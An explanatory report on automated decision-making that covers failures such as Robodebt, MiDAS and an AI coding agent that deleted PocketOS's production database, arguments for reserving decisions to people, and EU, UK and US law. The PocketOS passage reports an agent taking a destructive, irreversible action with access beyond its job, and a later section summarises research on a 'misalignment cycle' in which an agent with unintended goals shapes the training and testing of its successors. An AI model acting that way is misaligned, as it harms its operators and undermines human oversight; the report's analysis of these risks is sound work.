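The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours.

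Crane wrote his account while he still believed the recent data might be gone for good. Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate off-site backups for disasters, as the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

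Abdelwahab's account also shows that whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is carried out. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its request to Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately and the customer could not undo it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to both routes, so a customer could reverse the same mistake today.

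### What the failures have in common

Advanced AI played a small part in these failures. Robodebt and MiDAS relied on an average that anyone could calculate by hand, and Knight's loss came from old code on one server. Only PocketOS involved a modern AI agent, and it could do so much damage because its credential gave it far more access than the job required. An organisation that focuses its scrutiny on its most sophisticated software could easily overlook a simpler system that is more dangerous.

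In most of these cases, the harm happened unless someone intervened. People who did not answer a Robodebt letter ended up with a debt. Knight's software kept trading until someone stopped it, and Railway's interface deleted data without asking for confirmation. Such defaults put the burden of stopping the harm on whoever is least likely to act in time, such as a former benefit claimant who has moved house or an employee with 97 unread emails.

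Warnings existed in at least four of the five cases, but none could stop the system. Robodebt had legal advice and tribunal rulings, MiDAS had appeal decisions, and Knight had emails. Railway had a thread on its support forum, *Postgress volume lost*, in which a customer asks for help after losing a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee confirms there that deletion through the programming interface is immediate and permanent. Railway had documented this behaviour, so from its point of view the system was working as intended.

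The organisations had also automated making decisions but not correcting mistakes. Michigan had to review tens of thousands of fraud findings afterwards, and the Dutch commission gets through 900 people a year. Software can create cases much faster than these bodies can hire people to correct them.

### Comparing kinds of decision

The scores below are judgements about a serious but plausible error in each category. The rows on benefits and on payments and data draw on the five failures. The other rows are based on how such decisions usually work. Decisions within a category can differ widely.

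| Category | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Speed | Concealment | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and debt recovery | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Medical treatment and coverage | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit, housing and employment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Liberty and policing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical safety | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Payments and deletion of data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
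| Release or shutdown decisions at AI developers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Automated errors in credit, housing and employment decisions are hard to detect because each applicant sees only their own refusal. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant cannot easily tell whether they simply lost to a better candidate. By contrast, someone who receives a false debt notice knows that something is wrong.

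Medical decisions vary more than a single score shows. A patient can appeal a denial of coverage, but if software misreads a scan as healthy, the patient has nothing to appeal and may not learn of the mistake until the disease has progressed.

Failures in physical safety are almost the opposite of failures in credit decisions. If a driverless vehicle fails to brake, the failure is obvious within seconds, but an appeal can't undo the harm. The same software may also be running in thousands of other vehicles, so a fault that has hurt one person can threaten many more until the operator stops the fleet.

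The last row concerns decisions inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies increasingly use AI agents to do their own research, and the agents may soon make some of the major decisions as well. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, are concerned with "go/no-go" decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. The paper, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives these examples:

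- approving an expensive training run, or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, either inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing a saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment after a risk assessment
- shutting down AI agents or a training run
- retiring or replacing a model

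Pistillo and colleagues call the decisions that a company commits to keeping in human hands "non-delegable". These are reserved decisions, not non-delegable duties.

According to the paper, senior staff such as chief executives and safety committees still make these decisions, although people review less than 0.01% of the agents' daily actions. It is less clear which decisions the companies have promised to reserve for people. Anthropic, for example, is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

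The scores in this row are high because one bad decision could affect later ones. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI agent with unintended goals influences how the company trains and tests its next model. The new model may then have the same goals and greater abilities, and the tests that should reveal the problem may no longer be reliable. An agent that can approve releases could put such a model into use. People outside the company would bear much of the risk and have no way to contest the decision.

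This is a forecast, whereas the Robodebt and Knight failures happened. None of the five failures followed this path, so the scores for AI developers are the least certain in the table. Those scores also group together decisions that differ in how much harm they can do. Wrongly stopping a training run loses a company time and money, but a company that wrongly releases a dangerous model may be unable to recall it, particularly if outsiders have downloaded copies.

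### Whether severity alone should set the ranking

An organisation could rank its decisions by the worst harm each could do to one person. This would put deadly errors first, and no payment can undo a death. The rule is also easy to understand and harder to manipulate than a ranking based on estimated probabilities. Caetano and colleagues warn that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risks whenever the assessment leaves room for judgement.

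Ranking decisions by the harm done in a single case would miss the scale of Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government took an average of about A$1,970 from each person who paid, which is usually much less serious than a medical error, but the total across 381,000 people was A$751 million. If a fatal medical error led to compensation of A$5 million (an invented figure), about 150 such errors would add up to the same amount.

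Many people would object that harms do not add up in this way, and that no number of small financial losses is as bad as a single death. Totals in money also ignore how much more A$1,970 matters to someone living on benefits than to someone with savings. But the objection does not justify the severity ranking, because Robodebt's harm was not limited to small losses. When the same error reaches enough people, some of them will be ill, in debt or already in crisis. If a false debt had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe for the person who received it, 433,000 false debts would lead to about 43 catastrophes, although an official who considered a typical case would not expect any.

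Adding up the scores in the table does not solve the problem either, because reach multiplies the harm to each person, and a sum treats it as one more score to add. Benefits and debt recovery would come joint last, with 12 points, even though they account for three of the five failures described here. Caetano and colleagues decline to rank AI risks in general, because a risk that is irrelevant in one setting can be critical in another. An organisation will learn more from looking at the whole row for each of its own decisions.

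Severe harm and widespread harm also require different kinds of human oversight. If one wrong decision could kill or imprison someone, a person needs to review the case before the decision takes effect. If the likely harm to each person is small but the system handles hundreds of thousands of cases, people need to test the rule before the system starts and be able to stop it quickly. Having someone review every case would be a poor substitute. Many of Michigan's cases went to an investigator, and the state still reversed 44% of the fraud findings in those cases.

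## Arguments for and against reserving a decision to a person

Michigan's fraud cases showed that adding a person to a process does not by itself make the decisions right. Philosophers and lawyers have still given at least five reasons for reserving some decisions to people. Some of these reasons support having a reviewer before the commitment point, others support only an appeal afterwards, and one supports only making the organisation pay.

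### People catch errors that machines miss

1. Every automated system makes some errors.
2. A reviewer can recognise some of them, because the reviewer notices things that the system does not take into account.
3. The reviewer will remove more errors than they add.
4. So an organisation will make fewer errors if a person reviews its decisions.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one person looked into the result.

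Her story supports the first two premises, but the third depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors removes 100. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 196 errors, and the total rises from 200 to 296. Huq cites studies in which probation officers could override a statistical prediction of reoffending, and their overrides made the predictions less accurate.

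Letting reviewers overturn a decision only on a fact that someone can check, such as whether the system has confused two people with the same name, might work better than giving them a general power to second-guess a forecast. Few correct decisions would be at risk under this limit. The third premise therefore holds only for some reviews, and an organisation can find out whether it holds for its own only by measuring them.

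### Someone must be answerable

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, a person must be able to answer for it.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they controlled, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
3. Nobody has that control over a system that learns and acts by itself.
4. So the harm such a system does leaves nobody to answer for it, unless a person makes the decision.

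In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains the second and third premises using the example of an operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This no longer works when a machine keeps learning after its sale. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The lift was not defective, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

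The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the same reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He bases the first premise on respect, arguing that killing an enemy without anyone accepting responsibility treats that enemy like vermin, and that the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers cannot answer for choices they neither controlled nor predicted, much as parents do not answer for children who have left their care. The commanding officer could accept the risk of the weapon going wrong, as with artillery shells that may land off target, but holding the officer responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon decides for itself. The machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

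Neither philosopher thinks a human reviewer is a lasting solution. Matthias calls human checking the "trivial solution" and dismisses it because a diagnostic machine is meant for places that have no expert to check it. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat to force the person out of the decision. He also doubts that a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe is fully responsible for the shot.

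The third premise is open to challenge. Even if a firm cannot predict a particular error, it knows that its system will make some and chooses to use it anyway. Matthias replies that a reliability statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But people are regularly held responsible for risks they knowingly take, even when they cannot predict who will be hurt. The difficulty did not arise in Robodebt or MiDAS, because officials could have predicted exactly what a fixed averaging rule would do.

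A defender of the argument can answer that paying for harm is different from being to blame for it, and that relatives don't learn from a payment why someone died. That is true, but the people who can explain why are those who chose the system and set its limits, and usually not a clerk who approves its outputs one at a time. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most purposes, but a legislature can separate them and make a firm pay without finding anyone blameworthy. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accordingly treat assigning responsibility for learning robots as a matter of policy.

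### People deserve judgment from someone who can understand them

1. Some decisions pass judgment on a person, for example by finding that they lied.
2. To judge someone fairly, the decision-maker has to understand that person's situation and what the judgment will mean to them.
3. Only another person can understand this.
4. So a person must make such decisions.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated systems often rely too heavily on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. Software can calculate how much a claimant was overpaid, but fraud also depends on what the claimant knew and whether they meant to deceive the agency. In Michigan's fraud cases, MiDAS treated a mismatch in the figures as proof of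 that intent.

Huq objects that human judgment can be humiliating. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge a person in minutes, dislike them, and go through their failings in front of strangers. Some people would rather deal with a machine. Officials also don't always explain their decisions, and courts refuse many appeals without giving reasons. The third premise has also become harder to defend since 2024. A large language model can read a claimant's letter about an illness or a family crisis, so automation no longer has to leave such information out.

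An official who rushes a case does not disprove the duty this argument describes, but does show that the argument requires a person with enough time to listen. A better defence of the third premise relies on what blame is rather than on what machines can read. An official who finds that someone committed fraud condemns that person, and may deserve condemnation in return if the finding is wrong. A program that produces the same finding risks nothing and cannot be ashamed of a mistake. This defence works only for decisions that blame people, so it gives little reason to have a person decide whether an insurance policy covers a blood test.

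### Rules meet cases that nobody foresaw

1. To automate a decision under a fixed rule, an organisation settles in advance which facts count.
2. Some cases will depend on a fact that nobody thought to include.
3. In those cases, applying the rule can defeat its purpose.
4. So someone must have the discretion to depart from it.

Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review the changes. A system may therefore mishandle even cases that the rule's drafters foresaw.

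Huq answers that lawmakers often choose a fixed rule on purpose. Under a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, a driver can argue only about the speed, whereas a driver told to drive reasonably can offer many other excuses. If the law makes only a few listed facts relevant, a reviewer cannot act on any others. If the list is bad, the organisation should correct it for everybody, and making exceptions for individual complainants may delay that. People might still hope for mercy, but Huq thinks nobody has a right to it.

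This is a good answer where the law allows no exceptions. But many laws deliberately leave room for them, as the Australian power to waive tax interest did in *Pintarich*. Correcting a rule for everybody also takes time, and a patient whose operation is next week can't wait for that. Modern software may be able to spot an unusual case and even propose a sensible exception, but it would still need the authority to grant one, and an organisation may have good reason to give that authority only to people.

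### Separate judgments do not all fail together

1. A single system repeats the same fault in every case that the fault affects.
2. Different people make different mistakes.
3. Scattered errors do less damage than the same number of errors with one cause.
4. So many people should share some decisions, instead of leaving them all to one system.

The third premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose that officials decide 10,000 cases a year and have an independent 5% chance of error in each. They will make about 500 errors, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, so the total will almost always lie between 430 and 570. Now suppose that a system has a 5% chance each year of a fault that spoils every case, and otherwise makes no errors. It also averages 500 errors a year, but it makes 10,000 in about one year in 20 and none in the others.

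Independent judgments also give someone wrongly refused by one firm a chance of being accepted by another. If each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same system, with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten.

However, human errors are not independent, because officials share manuals, training and prejudices. Michigan's staff, for example, averaged wages in the same misleading way as the software. If every loan officer distrusts the addresses of the same 2% of applicants, those people will get no loan however many lenders they try. Differences between decision-makers can also be unfair. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines. According to Huq, differences between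 judges' sentences then increased sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions, so a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge heard the case.

Even partial independence makes a total failure less likely, so the objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The harder problem is that automated systems can vary too. Five lenders with separately built systems would make different mistakes, and one organisation can test a new system on a small share of its cases before relying on it. The argument therefore supports variety among decision-makers, whether or not they are human.

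### A sound system or a right to contest

Huq concludes that no argument of this kind justifies a general right to a human decision. His article concerns decisions by the state, but much of the reasoning applies to firms. He argues that every machine decision already involves human judgment, because people choose the system's training data, what it predicts and where its cut-off lies. A right to a human decision therefore adds something only if it requires a person to step in after the system has classified the individual, and Huq doubts that this does enough good.

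Huq instead suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses the term more broadly than statisticians, who call a score calibrated if, for example, 90% of the people it gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual performance standards of its industry. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Someone in Catherine Taylor's position would ask whether the whole system was sound, and an isolated mistake would not be enough to prove a wrong. Huq would keep machines away from questions that have no good measure, such as how much a teacher contributes, and from decisions with a moral component.

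One objection to individual appeals is that the people who appeal are not always the people with good cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to these parents, the total number of errors rises.

An example with invented figures shows how human review could increase the number of errors. Suppose that a system issues 10,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong, and that 1,000 people appeal, of whom only 50 were wrongly refused. A reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones. That corrects 40 errors but creates 95 wrong approvals, so the total number of errors rises from 200 to 255. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, however, the appeals prevent 120 units of harm and cause 95,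 so they are still worth having.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They classify such rights in two ways, summarised in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025). The first is by how much the law settles in advance. A contestation rule might give a patient 60 days to complain about a denial of coverage and the insurer 30 days to answer, while a contestation standard would only let the patient contest the denial and leave the details to others. The second is by whether the right covers only procedure or also gives the patient grounds for winning, such as an entitlement to any medically necessary treatment. Whatever its form, the right should arguably include notice, an explanation, an opportunity for human review and a way to correct the mistake.

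Challenges can also help people who never complain. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that challenges are a valuable way to discover systemic errors. The early appeals against MiDAS revealed such errors, but they also show the limits of challenges, because few claimants appealed and the agency did not act on the warning.

Each proposal therefore depends on the other. A right to a sound system does little unless someone has a reason to expose an unsound one, and Huq himself notes that agencies may have a financial incentive not to correct their records. People who do not contest decisions benefit little from a right to do so, unless a successful challenge obliges the organisation to look for the same error in other cases.

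### A system more accurate than every reviewer

If careful testing has proved a system more accurate than every available reviewer, the case for having people catch its errors is much weaker, but it does not disappear. The system might get 200 cases in 10,000 wrong and the best reviewer 500, yet the reviewer could still be right in some of those 200. Review would help if the reviewer intervened mostly in cases where the system had erred. Testing the system's accuracy does not establish whether the reviewer can identify those cases.

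The demand for someone answerable survives intact. However rare the errors become, someone still has to explain and pay for each one.

The claim to an understanding judgment also holds even if the system is more accurate, but honoring it would then harm some people. If human officials wrongly condemn 50 more innocent people in every 10,000 than the system would, those 50 suffer for a form of respect that benefits everyone else. Many people would reasonably prefer the system. However, it is unclear how anyone could prove that a system's findings of blame are more accurate. Testers can check a prediction of repayment against what the borrower later did, but they can usually check a finding of gross negligence only against another person's judgment.

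A related argument for reserving a decision to a person is that a person can use discretion when a rule makes no sense. A system that applies the rule perfectly will apply it even then. Accuracy tests may miss this problem because testers use cases they already have and measure results against a rule or a known outcome.

A separate judgment still has some value when an automated system is accurate on average, because a good average can hide errors that all fall on one group, and a later update could introduce new errors. But a second, independent system might guard against both problems better than a less accurate person would.

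### A reviewer who always agrees

A reviewer who would approve anything the system produced can be hard to detect, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also approve its output nearly every time.

Four of the arguments give no reason to keep such a reviewer, who catches no errors, makes no exceptions and doesn't understand the cases. A hundred such reviewers would all fail whenever the system did. They might also do harm, since an affected person may drop a justified complaint, believing that somebody has already considered it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises governments for relying on rules that merely require a person to oversee the system.

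When a reviewer signs off on a system's decisions without checking them, the only remaining argument for reserving those decisions to a person is that someone must be answerable, and that person need not be the reviewer. It is fair to hold the reviewer responsible for not checking if they had the time and authority to do so. But they still cannot explain why the system refused a particular claim, and their signature may draw blame away from the managers who chose the system.

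### What each argument supports

The need for discretion is the best general reason to involve a person before a decision takes effect. It applies when the law or the decision's purpose allows exceptions and a mistake would be hard to undo. People's claim to be judged with understanding also supports human review beforehand, but only for findings of blame, because a later appeal cannot fully take back an accusation. Catching errors is a reason for prior review only if the organisation has evidence that its reviewers prevent more harm than they cause.

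For routine decisions that the organisation can reverse, the arguments from discretion and understanding justify only a right to appeal to a person, rather than human review of every case. The affected person usually knows what is unusual about their case, so waiting for them to raise it takes far less work than having someone read every file. The argument from the value of separate judgments also supports an appeal, provided the person hearing it reaches a view without relying on the system's answer.

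The demand for someone answerable is only a reason to make the organisation pay and explain itself. The organisation can do both whether a person or a program decided the case, so the demand gives no reason to reserve the decision to a person.

Under these conclusions, Michigan could have let software calculate an overpayment, as long as the claimant actually learned of the right to appeal. An investigator would have had to decide whether the claimant intended fraud before the agency sent any accusation. The agency would have owed compensation for a false accusation in either case.

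## Decisions the law reserves to a person, and what counts as a person deciding

Most laws on automated decisions either forbid an organisation to leave certain decisions entirely to software, with some exceptions, or let the affected person ask for a human review afterwards. Few require outright that a person make the decision. The table compares the main rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and two US states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK GDPR is the version that Britain kept when it left the EU and has since amended.

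| Rule | Decisions covered | Adverse outcomes only? | When a person must act | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Yes, in its original form |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | No | Usually afterwards, on request | Yes, since 5 February 2026 |
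| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract, and equally harmful decisions | Yes | A person must make the decision | Yes, but it works through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk | No | While the system is in use or, for remote biometric identification, before anyone acts on a match | No, it starts to apply in December 2027 |
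| California's health insurance law | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | Yes | A clinician must make the decision | Yes, since 1 January 2025 |
| California's automated decision rules | Decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care | No | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | No, duties start on 1 January 2027 |
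| Colorado's 2026 law | A similar list, plus insurance and essential government services | Yes, for human review | Afterwards, on request | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

### The European restriction

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying on automated processing alone when a ruling involved assessing someone's behaviour. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The article is not limited to refusals, although people have little reason to challenge an approval.

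As an exception, an organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that can rely on the contract exception may therefore send an automated refusal and involve a loan officer only if the applicant asks for one.

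Article 22 describes a "right", but it applies whether or not a person invokes it. The EU's data protection authorities took this position in guidelines in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. An organisation that makes a decision covered by the article without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million after finding that no person had taken part in the company's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud. A driver with a deactivated account can't earn anything through the app. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the CNIL.

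Uber plans to appeal. It argues that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Whether it automated permanent deactivations is a factual dispute. The argument that suspensions were brief is weaker, because even a short one can cost a driver a week's rent. Uber also objects to the size of the fine and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

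In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would list when an organisation may decide by software alone, instead of giving people a right not to face such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

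National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have shared some of that concern. The proposed compromise in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition. But it adds a clarification to the preamble that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The prohibition's contract exception would then cover many more decisions. For example, a bank with plenty of loan officers currently has difficulty showing that it needs software to refuse applicants, and the clarification would remove most of that difficulty.

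The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the original Article 22 continues to apply.

Britain has already changed its version of the rule, and since February 2026 an organisation there may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about those decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If a decision uses "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

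### Decisions that a person must make

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, including the self-employed. Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful. Software may still reinstate an account by itself. Unlike the GDPR, the article has no exception for consent or for decisions that a contract makes necessary, so a platform could not defend automatic suspensions on either ground.

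The directive also requires platforms to give workers written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. Most workers can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Staff who oversee the automated systems must have authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing their job. Few other laws on human review offer this protection, although an employee who repeatedly overrules the company's software may well worry about the consequences.

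Article 10(5) makes no exception for emergencies, which is a drawback of such a strict rule. If criminals take over a driver's account at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend it, even though a short automatic freeze would protect the driver and customers.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country has missed that deadline, a driver normally cannot sue a private platform under the directive alone, because directives bind governments.

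In health insurance decisions, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

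At the imaginary health insurer with six decision points, this law reserves only part of the workflow for a person. Software could reject a request because the patient's membership had ended, since that is a question of eligibility. It could also approve an MRI scan without a clinician. But if a doctor requested 12 sessions of physiotherapy, only a clinician could decide to approve six instead, because that would modify the request.

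Other states have similar laws with important differences in wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, so a clinician could still rely heavily on its recommendation. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Texas forbids using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read literally, that could prevent a clinician from basing part of a denial on a software score. None of these laws protects everyone in the state, because federal law largely stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

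### Oversight and later review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly covers how developers design high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A deployer could meet this standard by having an employee monitor the system, even if no person made the individual decisions.

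Remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people, is the exception. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would miss one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. Their mistakes will not be fully independent if both look at the same blurred image. EU or national law may waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where it considers the check disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to arrest or deportation, so the waiver could remove the safeguard where people most need it.

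A separate omnibus for the AI Act became law in July 2026 and postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 before its main duties took effect. The replacement permits automated decisions and applies when software materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. A person who receives an adverse outcome can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, but the deployer has to provide this only as far as is commercially reasonable. A firm with a million customers could argue that reviewing every complaint would cost too much, although a firm that size also causes more harm when its system is wrong.

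### When a score is itself the decision

Many of these rules depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Court of Justice considered that question in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

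The Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. They would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how the score worked. SCHUFA, which produced the score, would know but would have no duty to explain it, because it would not count as having made a decision.

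A single refusal can therefore involve two decisions, one by the credit bureau and one by the bank. The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores probably meets the test, while one that uses the score alongside a long interview and refuses 60% of them may not. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

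### What a reviewer has to do

In Britain, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has drafted an explanation of that phrase. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
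- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand how the system works and where it can go wrong
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should meet these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and the organisation should record how they were involved. They must act before the commitment point, when the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering data for it to process does not count as human involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement.

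In an ICO example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. If the HR manager reviews the record and decides to issue a warning, a person has made the decision. The law also requires organisations to consider how far a decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO says this matters because a complex profile can be hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

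This guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and its *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In October it asked firms for evidence about AI agents to help it write the code, as Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

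The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. The law firm guide Chambers reports that these employers did not realise this. An employer that does not realise it is making such decisions will not have told rejected applicants that they can ask for a person to reconsider.

California's privacy regulator applies its automated decision rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

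If its reviewers meet this definition, a business does not have to follow the rules for automated decisions. Otherwise, it must generally let people opt out of automation for significant decisions or offer them an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to overstate what their reviewers do.

The British and Californian definitions focus on the reviewer's work, whereas SCHUFA focuses on how much the outcome depends on the score, so the same process can pass one test and fail the other.

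### A clerk who may override but never does

Suppose a clerk at a lender confirms 5,000 refusals in a year and never reverses one, despite having full authority to do so. That authority alone does not satisfy the ICO's draft or California's definition, since both also require the clerk to examine each case.

A clerk who reviews 5,000 of a lender's automated refusals and reverses none may still have reviewed them carefully. If 2% of the refusals were wrong and a careful clerk would notice half of those, the lender should expect about 50 reversals, and there would be almost no chance of seeing none. But if only one refusal in 10,000 was wrong, a clerk who noticed half the errors would have about a 78% chance of finding nothing to reverse. To judge the review, a regulator would need to know how long the clerk spent on each file, which documents they opened and what reasons they recorded. A lender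 that kept no such records would struggle to defend its process.

In the EU, the clerk's reason for agreeing also matters. If the clerk refused applicants because a credit bureau had given them low scores, the bureau probably made an automated decision under SCHUFA. A clerk who reached the same conclusions from the applicants' payslips and bank statements would not have drawn strongly on the score. After 5,000 agreements in a row, however, the lender would have trouble persuading a court that the clerk had worked this way.

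### A person who sees only the cases the system selected

An employer receives 400 applications for a job. Its software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 carefully and chooses whom to interview. The recruiter has decided on those 20 applicants, but the software has rejected the other 380. Reading the 20 carefully does not count as human involvement in the 380 rejections, because the recruiter never saw those applications.

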